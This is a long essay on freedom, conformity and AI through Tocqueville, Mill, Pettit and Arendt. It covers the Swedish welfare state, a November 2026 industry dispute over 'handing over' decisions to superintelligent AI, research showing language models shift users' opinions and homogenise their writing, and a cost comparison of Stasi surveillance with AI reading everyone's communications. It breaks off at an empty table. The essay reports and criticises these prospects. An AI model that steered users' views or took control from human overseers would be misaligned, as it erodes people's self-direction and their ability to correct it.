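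Halikias thinks Tocqueville goes beyond both sides by claiming that a belief in equality can itself produce impersonal dependence. An aristocratic master openly treated his servants as inferiors, but custom also gave him duties towards them. In a democracy, employer and worker make a contract as equals. The employer owes nothing beyond the wage, and a factory worker depends on employers in general, though not on any particular one. Because employer and worker both profess to be equals, neither can easily say what is wrong.

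If Kolodny is right, someone an office treats badly may be worse off than a servant without being anyone's inferior. This affects what she can do about it, because she has no master to escape or overthrow.

### One person at the head of a mass organisation

Tocqueville thought an elected guardian "infinitely preferable" to a constitution that concentrated all the powers of government in a person or body that answered to nobody. He wrote that elected rulers may sometimes oppress people more but degrade them less, and that people who give up their independence to a government that depends on them get some public benefit in return.

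This concession is often a good reply to the claim that collectives are worse than tyrants, but it does not simply favour collectives over individuals. Tocqueville feared unaccountable bodies as well as unaccountable individuals, so his warning would also apply to an unelected ruling committee and to Arendt's bureaucracy. He and Arendt agree here because both care about whether those who hold power must answer for it.

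The twentieth century proved Tocqueville wrong about tyrants. He expected democratic governments to become violent only rarely and briefly, and thought that modern people, with their mild manners, had more to fear from guardians than from tyrants. But the governments of Stalin, Hitler and Mao killed millions of people, and no elected welfare state has done anything close to that to its citizens. Anyone who thinks collective power is worse than personal rule therefore has to explain why the worst regimes of the century had one man at the top.

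Unlike Nero, each of these men led a party with millions of members and had police, files and local branches that could find a victim in a remote village. Arendt noted that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* describes her *Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) as a study of Nazism and Stalinism. She thought such regimes were new, and her *Authority in the Twentieth Century* distinguishes totalitarian domination from tyranny and from the one-party dictatorships of the fascists and early communists.

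The combination of a leader and an organisation was more dangerous than either alone. A leader can choose a new enemy overnight, which a majority or a civil service can rarely do, but needs an organisation to carry out the decision everywhere, because a few hundred officials cannot. Tocqueville had seen this possibility in 1835. He wrote, in a sentence Schleifer quotes, that a tyrannical power commanding in the people's name has the moral strength of the majority and acts with "the decision, speed, and tenacity of a single man".

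Mill saw a similar danger in combining public opinion with state power. In the England of his day, public opinion constrained people more than in most of Europe, but the law constrained them less because the majority still saw the government as representing someone else's interests. He predicted that once the majority felt the government's power was their own, individuals would have as much to fear from the government as they already had from public opinion.

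Tocqueville also thought that one form of rule could lead to the other. People who had lost the habit of governing themselves would choose bad representatives, and a nation tired of its representatives and of itself might create freer institutions or submit to a single master. The three dictatorships give this only limited support. Germany fits loosely, because it had a strong civil service and had introduced state insurance for sickness and old age in the 1880s. But Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 were poor countries where no mild guardian had ever looked after most people, and their new rulers built much of the organisation themselves.

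The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Collective power reaches further into ordinary life than one ruler can alone, but it has been most destructive when one unaccountable person commanded it.

### Tocqueville's forecast and the Swedish welfare state

Modern welfare states such as Sweden do much of what Tocqueville expected of the guardian, so they offer a test of his forecast that people under such a state would become timid and alike. The Swedish state takes financial responsibility for the elderly, and students can get aid whatever their parents earn (Tragardh, 2023, *The Swedish Theory of Love*). Sweden also began to tax people individually in 1971 (Tragardh, 2022). In Tragardh's account, the Swedish social contract is meant to free workers, women and children from unequal relationships, because only people who don't depend on each other can love each other freely.

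Tragardh and his fellow historian Henrik Berggren call this model "statist individualism". The University of Washington's *Crossing North 21* describes it as one in which the state supports individual autonomy. Family, landlords and neighbours, like the state, can make people conform, and a Swede whose income doesn't depend on them can more easily ignore them. This reverses the argument of Tocqueville, who feared a distant state that would weaken people's ties to those around them. Halikias grants that Tocqueville's impersonal state and market may still be better than the personal dependence that flourishes in small, intimate settings.

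Swedes do not describe themselves as a timid flock in the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of people in many countries since 1981. Tragardh thinks the results make Sweden possibly the most individualistic society in the world. Axess, a Swedish magazine, reports that people in the Nordic countries, especially Sweden, stand out in the survey for the importance they give to self-realisation and personal autonomy, and that God, nation and family values matter less to them.

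Other countries with modern administrations have not generally become less individualist either. *From Self-Transcendence to Collective Transcendence* summarises research covering 78 countries over 51 years, which found that individualism rose in most of them, and faster in the more developed ones. According to *Cultures and Persons*, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that emancipative values, which favour people's freedom to choose how they live, had risen in almost every country in his sample, and fastest in knowledge economies. However, he extrapolated some of the earlier scores from later ones. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the trend continued in the survey's sixth wave, from 2011 to 2014.

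Some evidence is more mixed. *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* reports that in the United States, the share of people who called independence an important quality for children to learn rose between 1981 and 2006, and the share who put obedience first fell between 1986 and 2008. These figures come from Hamamura's comparison of long-running surveys in the United States and Japan. But *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* recounts that in both countries, Hamamura found that answers to some questions had become more individualist and answers to others more collectivist.

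*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared the values of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. It found that values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had drawn away from the rest of the world. Over the same period, geographical closeness became a stronger predictor of similar values. Swedes, for example, may have come to differ more from people in distant countries while growing more like their Nordic neighbours.

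These studies mostly compare countries by wealth and development, and rich countries tend to have both large administrations and individualist values, so the studies don't prove that a large administration makes people individualist. Welzel found that wealth and emancipative values each predicted later growth in the other. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* found instead that secular and cosmopolitan values predicted later growth in wealth, education and democracy, but not the other way round. Still, the evidence shows that a state can manage pensions, schooling and care for nearly everyone without its people coming to value conformity more.

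The survey is weaker evidence about whether people live differently from one another. National averages can rise while everyone becomes more alike, and a country where everyone gave the same enthusiastic answer about self-realisation would score very high. Tocqueville's Americans also prided themselves on thinking for themselves, and he thought they mostly reached the same conclusions. The answers about tolerance are better evidence against him, because people who live unusually have less to fear from a tolerant majority. But Mill warned that people can tolerate dissent on one subject and not on another, and a survey covers only the subjects its designers thought to ask about.

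Tocqueville was closer to right about isolation. He imagined citizens who lived apart, cared only for their children and close friends, and turned to the state when they needed help. Worldcrunch describes loneliness as one consequence of statist individualism and reports that 900,000 Swedes over 60 live alone, though not everyone who lives alone is lonely. *The soul of Swedes*, The Critic's review of Berggren and Tragardh's book, notes that people who no longer depend on their families depend on the impersonal state instead. Berggren and Tragardh answer that this grew from a widespread wish for autonomy and was not imposed from above by social engineers. Tocqueville expected people to choose their guardian, so that answer would not have reassured him.

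Sweden's government also has to win elections, so its example doesn't show how people would fare under an unaccountable guardian. A Swedish student keeps her grant if she falls out with her parents, but she might have fewer people to fall back on than her great-grandmother had if she came into conflict with the state.

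## Which freedom is at stake, and what individual variety is

The Swedish student can defy her parents more easily than her great-grandmother could, but she depends more on an office that could stop her grant. Whether she is freer depends on what freedom is. Political philosophers have mostly understood it as non-interference, non-domination or self-direction.

### Three conceptions of freedom

On the simplest view, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing things or forces her to do them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). It depends on how much others interfere with her, not on who governs her, so Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a good deal of freedom and that a democracy might take it away.

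Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not they use it. The historian Quentin Skinner traced the idea to Roman law, which defined a slave as someone in another person's power, so a person whose owner was indulgent or away was still a slave.

"At will" has a technical meaning. Pettit first called interference arbitrary if the person interfering doesn't have to consider the interests and opinions of the person affected. He later called it arbitrary if the person affected has no share in controlling it. A tax that voters could repeal therefore doesn't dominate them, even though it takes their money. Arbitrary power can also be predictable. A master who follows a strict timetable still has arbitrary power if he wrote the timetable and could change it whenever he liked.

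Freedom as self-direction, which Berlin called positive liberty, means running one's life by one's own judgment. Ignorance, addiction or a habit of pleasing others can take it away even if nobody interferes. Lazar notes that such theories usually also require a decent range of options and enough information to choose wisely among them.

Berlin thought the wish to be one's own master was legitimate but easy to abuse. The abuse starts with dividing a person into a rational "real" self and a lower self with passing desires. Someone else then claims to know what the real self wants, and perhaps identifies that self with a nation, a class or a church. Forcing the person to do something then looks like setting her free. Berlin was thinking of political movements, which knew little about most of the people they claimed to speak for. An AI system that had read someone's messages for ten years could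 make the same claim more convincingly.

### Four test cases

The three conceptions often agree, since a prisoner is unfree on all of them. They disagree about the cases in this table.

| | Non-interference | Non-domination | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind master who never interferes | Free | Unfree | Free, unless she lives to please him |
| A state that records everything and never acts on it | Free | Unfree if officials could use the records at will | Free, unless she changes how she lives because of the records |
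| An adviser so good that everyone always follows it | Free | Free only if people can check the adviser and leave it | Unfree if she no longer judges for herself |
| A machine that applies fixed rules without caprice | Unfree wherever a rule stops her | Depends on who can change the rules | Depends on how much the rules leave to her |

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view of freedom as non-interference, respond to the example of the kind master by arguing that a master makes people less free to the extent that he is likely to interfere. Most real masters are fairly likely to interfere, so this view and Pettit's usually both imply that their subjects are unfree. The two views differ only about a master who is certain never to interfere, and there is no known example of one.

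The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. He argues that if the mere ability to interfere with people makes them unfree, then nobody is ever free, because anyone's neighbours could band together against them. One reply is that neighbours can't act as a group until they are organised, as a majority with a party and a government already is. If that is right, domination by a collective begins when the collective gets organised.

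The state that only keeps records is harder to trust than the kind master, because the claim that it never acts on them can only describe what it has done so far. The files will outlast the officials who collected them, so trusting this government with them also means trusting every later government that could open them. On Pettit's view, the state may keep the files only if there is a check that officials can't bypass, such as a court. If records silence people, as Aristotle thought informers did, they also reduce self-direction.

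The adviser forces nobody to do anything. Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty*. He granted that a man might be guided along a good path and kept from harm without using his own judgment, but asked what he would then be worth as a human being. Cosmos Institute separates agency, which is getting things done, from autonomy, which is reasoning for oneself. It imagines a journalist who files stories faster with an AI assistant, while every rival on her beat asks the same assistant and gets the same angle.

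But a good teacher also shapes how people think. Cosmos Institute replies that a teacher prepares students to eventually set their own questions, while a guardian is content to be needed forever. This reply doesn't account for doctors. Many patients follow their doctor's advice all their lives without understanding it, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them unfree. A better reply is that a doctor advises on one part of life and leaves patients to decide what to do with their health. People would have nothing left to decide if they all followed one adviser on everything, including what to want.

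The adviser might also expose people to domination, because whoever controls it could mislead everyone who follows it, and Pettit counts manipulation as a kind of interference. Lazar cites 2023 research that found that people who write with a politically opinionated language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) shift their opinions towards the model's. Followers could protect themselves by comparing advisers, but if one is much better than the rest, they may have no good way to tell when it is wrong.

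Berlin's warning applies most to the case of the adviser. If freedom means acting on one's best reasons, and the adviser can identify those reasons better than anyone, a law that made its advice compulsory would seem to make people freer.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies disagreed about whether people should let superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, make decisions for them if it would decide better. Such an AI would be close to this adviser. Critics call letting it decide "handover".

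In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies, because people thought this was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the argument on 18 November in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) as his personal view, not OpenAI's.

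In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they intended. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and where most of humanity would get to consent. The question about consent would remain even if the AI were certain to be benevolent, because people would still be under its power.

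Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November) that support for handing some decisions to superintelligent AI was common inside Anthropic. Her unnamed sources said that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have agency over the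 future.

Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will, calling the suggestion "absurd". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought limits might be needed on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI systems. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine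 human oversight.

Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements but thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence.

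The two sides' stated positions are close. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a self-driving car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. It works less well for public decisions. A system that allocates hospital beds is completing a task, but it is also governing the patients. Much of a modern state's work is like this, so a government could refuse to hand over governance to AI and still automate most of it.

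An adviser that everyone follows may produce the same decisions as a ruler that everyone obeys, but people can, at least in principle, ignore the adviser. After thirty years of following it, though, they might not know how to decide for themselves, and a right to take decisions back would then be of little use. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

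### Rule by a machine that plays no favourites

Some thinkers believed fixed rules could protect people from domination. In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that depending on things does not harm freedom, while depending on people does. If laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, he thought, depending on people would become like depending on things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that someone who obeys general rules, laid down without her case in mind, is not subject to another person's will. A machine that enforces such rules and can't take bribes or hold grudges would seem to satisfy both of them.

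However, the people who wrote the machine's rules can probably rewrite them, so their power may be arbitrary in Pettit's sense even if the machine always treats similar people alike. A rule can also be general and predictable but still oppressive, such as one requiring everyone to attend the same church.

Hayek admitted that general rules could severely restrict liberty, but he thought this unlikely because the people who make and apply the rules also have to live under them. A machine doesn't have to live under the rules it applies, whereas a human clerk applying the church rule would have had to attend church, even if he thought the rule was cruel. The machine's owners might also have to follow the rules, unless they exempt themselves.

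Suppose instead that nobody can change the machine's rules, perhaps because the people who wrote them died without leaving a way to do so. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person or an organised group, can dominate people, and that a mere system is not an agent. By that definition, the machine does not dominate the people living under it. On Halikias's reading, Tocqueville would have disagreed, because he thought people could be in servitude to public opinion or the market without having a master.

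Whichever of them is right about the word, the person who wants to skip church is unfree in the plain sense that something people built stops her. Lazar thinks people subject to power should be able to understand and contest decisions, and to have those responsible reviewed and, for persistent misconduct, dismissed. A machine might explain its decisions better than a clerk, but if nobody can change its rules, she has nobody to appeal to. Being ruled by a machine can therefore make people unfree even without an arbitrary human will behind it. It is usually domination too, because someone can usually change the machine's rules.

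### A free people can be alike

Individual variety is how much people actually differ from one another, which is distinct from how free they are. People who joined a community by choice and are free to leave may still dress, eat and pray alike. The Ottoman Empire contained many faiths and languages, but it was ruled by a sultan, and someone born into one of its religious communities lived largely under that community's law. The empire's variety depended partly on people not being free to leave the group they were born into.

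Variety between groups is also different from variety within them. Suppose everyone in one village is Catholic and everyone in the next is Protestant. If half of each village moves to the other, the overall numbers of Catholics and Protestants stay the same, but each village now has both. A traveller might complain that the villages have become alike, but someone thinking of changing her faith would now have neighbours who already hold the other one.

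A state can therefore reduce variety without making anyone less free, for example by building roads, and it can destroy freedom without reducing variety, as Rome often did. Anyone making the argument about AI has to show both that people would become more alike and that some power would be responsible.

### Why variety might be worth having

The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt argued in *The Limits of State Action*, written in 1791 and 1792, that the purpose of human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. He thought this required both freedom and a variety of situations, because even a free person develops poorly in monotonous surroundings. No one can develop every ability, so people also need others unlike themselves to learn from. Humboldt thought that if the state looked after its citizens' welfare, they would become alike and less energetic, so it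 should only keep them safe.

Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French liberal, had a more political argument. His *The Spirit of Conquest and Usurpation* (1814), an attack on Napoleon, has a chapter on uniformity. Constant found it odd that uniformity had never been more popular than in a revolution made in the name of liberty. Modern conquerors, he wrote, want the same laws, the same measures and if possible the same language everywhere, so that nothing interrupts their view. They dislike local customs because the loyalties these create can lead to resistance. Once the customs are gone, he argued, people are isolated individuals, and power rolls over them as if over sand. Tocqueville later saw the same taste for uniformity in eighteenth-century reformers, writing in a passage that Halikias quotes that "diversity itself is odious to them".

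Constant was defending local customs rather than individual eccentrics. A village that resisted Paris might also have treated its own dissenters harshly. Still, he identifies a motive for uniformity other than administrative convenience. If customs help people to resist, a ruler who could administer any number of them with no extra effort would still want to get rid of them.

Mill used Humboldt's words as the epigraph of *On Liberty* and devoted its third chapter to individuality. He argued that people exercise judgment only when they make choices, so someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs only the ape-like ability to imitate. He also argued that people differ as much in what suits them as they do in shoe size, and that because nobody knows for certain which way of life is best, society needs people to try different ones so that others can see the results.

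His argument about judgment supports free choice more than variety. If a thousand people each thought hard and chose the same life, they would all have used their judgment. The argument about experiments supports variety itself, because people who all live alike have nothing to compare their lives with. It also explains why variety benefits conventional people, most of whom will never join a commune but can learn from those who did.

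Mill used China as a warning, believing it had stagnated because it had made its people all alike. This was a poor example, since Chinese rulers had tolerated a wide range of local beliefs and customs. He was more perceptive about England, writing that people there read and saw the same things and went to the same places. He blamed this partly on schooling, trade and better transport, which nobody had introduced to suppress eccentricity.

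### How to measure variety

The easiest way to measure variety is to count kinds of belief or behaviour, but a count doesn't reflect how common each kind is. Ecologists and linguists often use an effective number instead. If a share pᵢ of people holds belief i, the effective number of beliefs is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If four faiths each have a quarter of the population, the effective number is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2, although all four still exist.

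This measure treats any two beliefs as equally different, so two kinds of Baptist add as much variety as a Baptist and a Buddhist. Researchers who study texts therefore often measure how far apart the texts are in meaning. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A high average similarity across a group's texts means low variety.

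In a 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found rivers in 80.5% of 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, along with many rarer metaphors, which gave an effective number of metaphors of 6.2. But some answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that settled on one, the effective number was only 1.9.

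Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed clearly different ideas, 20 to 32% still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Same-prompt pairs in general passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains unexplained. Neither team asked people for metaphors about time, and people may compare it to a river just as often as the models do.

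### What happens when people write with the same models

Experiments from 2024 found that people often don't reject what a model suggests, although doing so could keep similar models from making people similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes several of these experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more like one another.

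*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested which kind of help causes this. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped explain their own metaphors. The table shows how similar each group's metaphors were to the average of the others on the same topic.

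| | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI polishes the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but not measurably so when people supplied the ideas and the AI polished the wording. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors varied more than the native speakers', but with AI ideas this difference was no longer detectable. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, polishing also made the texts more alike, because the AI standardised the wording even though it left people's ideas unchanged.

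Individual writers still had a reason to use the AI's ideas, because 351 independent raters generally judged metaphors written with them more creative. A writer who wants a high rating for her own metaphor has little reason to care how much it resembles everyone else's.

AI help with longer texts can change the argument as well as the style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly let 55 of them use an AI model. The 27 who relied on it heavily wrote essays that clustered tightly together, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The 28 who used the AI little or not at all wrote essays much like those of the group without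 it.

This comparison has a weakness, because people chose how much to use the AI. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been the ones who let it write the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test, using 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. They compared the students' own revisions with revisions by models from three companies. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while all three models moved the essays in the same direction. Even when told only to correct the grammar, the models often changed a writer's conclusion.

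Some studies found that AI does not always make writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put detectable amounts of AI text into their essays, but the essays did not become more alike. The traces were gone a week later, when the students wrote without AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI made them better and more alike in some respects, but more varied in others, including how many perspectives they considered. With a more specific prompt, the same model made the depth of argument more varied instead of less. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

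There is fairly good evidence that people who let an AI supply their ideas or rewrite their text write more like one another. How much more depends on how they use the AI, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the effect lasts after they stop using it. The experiments also tested expression, which is only one part of individual variety, since people who write similar essays can still live very differently.

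### Whether convenience can suppress anyone

Suppression normally means that someone prevents people from being different or penalizes them for it. By that standard, nobody in these experiments was suppressed. Abdulhai and colleagues offered 55 people an AI to help with an essay, and the twelve who refused to let it write any of the text faced no penalty. If millions of people choose the same convenient tool and come to sound alike, society loses variety, but its members are no less free from interference. The same is true when a minority language dies out because parents prefer to teach their children a more useful one.

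This changes once people lose something by refusing. An employer may require staff to use the tool, or a benefits office may use software that can process only applications written in the usual way. An applicant who writes in dialect then loses money for being different, even if nobody at the office objects to her dialect. The effect is suppression, though perhaps nobody intends it, and it is the kind that Tocqueville's guardian would practise.

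Convergence can also create a new power. If most people draft their letters, essays and complaints with a few models, whoever controls those models could make one opinion slightly easier to express than another, and few users would notice. Pettit would call this power domination even if no one ever used it. Competition might help, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles could show writers a wider range of ideas than one general assistant does. But the three models that revised the essays about self-driving cars came from different companies and still changed them in the same direction, so having several companies to choose from may not give people much variety in style.

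Mill thought that people soon become unable to imagine diversity once they have gone without it for a while. A government that wanted to punish unusual opinions would then have fewer to punish, and fewer people would defend those who still held them.

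## Surveillance by informers and surveillance by machines

Before a government can punish an unusual opinion, it has to find out who holds it. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt described a filing system that the Okhrana, the political police of the last tsars, reportedly invented for this purpose. Each suspect had a large card with his name in a red circle in the middle. Smaller red circles stood for his political friends, green circles for his other acquaintances, and brown circles for people who knew his friends but had never met him. Lines between the circles showed who knew whom.

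Arendt noted that only the size of the card limited this method. In theory, one gigantic sheet could show how everyone in a country was connected, though she thought making it would be "somewhat difficult". She believed totalitarian police dreamed of having such a map on the office wall. Police had long wanted to know what people thought, and had tortured them to find out. The map would show only who knew whom and how well, but Arendt found it more frightening because it could help the police remove a person so completely that nobody remembered him.

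The argument's third premise is that AI weakens the remaining limits on power. For surveillance, this depends on which part of the police's work was difficult. Surveillance takes four steps: collecting what people say and do, linking it to the right person and their other records, interpreting it, and acting on the result. For example, a waiter reports that a customer joked about the president. A clerk finds her file and sees that her brother has emigrated. An officer decides that she meant the joke seriously, and her employer then refuses her a promotion. If the police have no informer, or nobody to read his reports, the other steps are of little use.

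The Okhrana had very few people for any of these steps. The CIA's *Paris Okhrana 1885-1905* cites Aleksei Vassiliev, the tsar's last director of police, who said it never had more than a thousand men in all of Russia. The 1897 census counted about 125 million people, so each man would have had some 125,000 to watch. Provincial branches normally had two or three employees. Vassiliev had reasons to play down his organisation, but even several times as many men could only have watched known revolutionaries and their friends. Victor Serge, in *What everyone should know about repression*, mentions office workers whose job was to read revolutionaries' letters, but nobody could have read everyone's letters.

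### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, came much closer to watching a whole population. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka 2012) reports that in 1989 it had 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16.4 million people. It had one employee for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. If the full-time staff had spent ten hours a day watching people, each East German would have received a little over three minutes of attention a day, compared with a tenth of a second in the Roman provinces.

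Estimates of the number of Stasi informers differ, but *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives 142,000 for the 1980s. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly met a Stasi officer to report on their friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned away volunteers. It rarely forced anyone to inform. Some did so out of conviction and others for personal advantage.

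An informer could do two of the four steps at once. She heard what a colleague said, and she might know him well enough to tell whether he was planning to flee the country or just complaining about his boss. A hidden microphone could collect the same words, but someone at the Stasi then had to listen to the recording and work out what he meant.

The Stasi linked its information on paper. Its central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and its indexes contained about 39 million cards. The archive that now keeps its records holds 111 kilometres of documents, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi Records Archive*. Some files are a few pages long, while others fill more than a hundred volumes and record much of a person's life. Lichter and colleagues also mention two million tapped telephone conversations, or about one for every eight East Germans. The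 Stasi could therefore collect something about almost anyone, but had enough staff to study only some people closely.

It often acted on what it learned without arresting anybody. A student whose views it disliked might not get a university place, and a worker might lose a promotion. It also spread distorted stories with enough truth in them to ruin a reputation or a friendship. Relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too.

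In Jedlitschka's view, the myth that the Stasi was everywhere did much to keep most people obedient. East Germans knew that the Stasi existed but not whom it was watching, so even people with almost empty files had reason to be careful. Aristotle noticed the same effect among Greeks who feared eavesdroppers.

The regime fell despite the Stasi's knowledge. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in the autumn of 1989, the authorities did not fire on them, and by January 1990 the government had to dissolve the Stasi.

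### Counties with more and fewer informers

Simply comparing heavily watched places with others can't show whether the informers did lasting damage, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's central government decided almost everything, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods of surveillance, so these counties could have similar people and the same national policies but different numbers of informers.

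A county might still have more informers than its neighbour because of something about the county itself, so Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's number from the average in the rest of its district. This isolated the part of the difference that came from the district office's practices. They then used a survey of the same households, conducted since 1990, to follow people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell, including those who had moved away.

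The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 14. People from counties with 14 more informers per 10,000 trusted strangers less, by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and were more inclined to repay bad treatment in kind, by 0.18. They earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

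The effect on any one person's trust is small. It would move someone from the middle of the scale to about the 46th percentile, but it was still measurable in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had closed. The losses of trust and civic engagement appeared before the economic losses, which fits the explanation that people who don't trust each other find it harder to do business. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, also reports fewer patents, less self-employment and a shrinking population in the more heavily watched counties. It estimates that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without spying.

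Comparing counties across a district border doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of surveillance, because the party leaders in one district may have been harsher than their neighbours in other ways too. It also can't detect harm that the Stasi did equally everywhere, such as any fear that came from people in every county hearing the same stories.

None of these measures shows whether East Germans became more alike. People who distrust strangers can still hold unusual opinions, though they will find it harder to meet others who share them. Such people are closer to the subjects Aristotle's tyrant wanted, who cannot act together, than to the uniform citizens under Tocqueville's guardian.

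### More information than anyone could read

By the 2010s, computers had made it much easier to collect and link information, but people still had to interpret most of it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data the agency was gathering about people's communications. James Ball, who had reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, wanted to "collect it all". The agency could not analyse that much data as it came in. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, the success it could point to was catching someone who had sent $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group.

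Ball gives London's cameras as another example. They are everywhere, but for most of the day nobody watches what they record, as people find out when someone steals their bicycle. Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, thinks people still have some of their liberties only because of this incompetence.

### What it would cost to read everything

A rough calculation shows how much AI changes this. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) describes a study that used short recordings of 2,197 people to estimate how much they talked. The average fell from about 16,000 words a day in 2005 to about 13,000 in 2018. There is less evidence about how much people write. Quartz's *A typical Briton will write more than Charles Dickens* reports an old British poll in which people sent about 14 texts a day, at an estimated 35 words each, or 490 words a day without emails or anything written at work. Speech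 and texts together come to about 13,500 words a day. Doubling the number of written words would hardly change that total, because most people speak much more than they write.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one reader would need 57 minutes to read everything one person says and writes in a day. A country of 16 million people, about the population of East Germany, would require 15 million hours of reading a day. If readers worked eight hours a day for 220 days a year, the state would need 3.1 million of them, almost a fifth of the population and 34 times the staff of the Stasi. At $20,000 each, they would cost $63 billion a year.

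AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 13,500 words make about 18,000 tokens. Suppose the state adds 2,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the person, and the model produces 500 tokens in reply, including any reasoning. The table shows the cost at the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic published for three of their models in 2025.

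| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | One person for a day | 16 million people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
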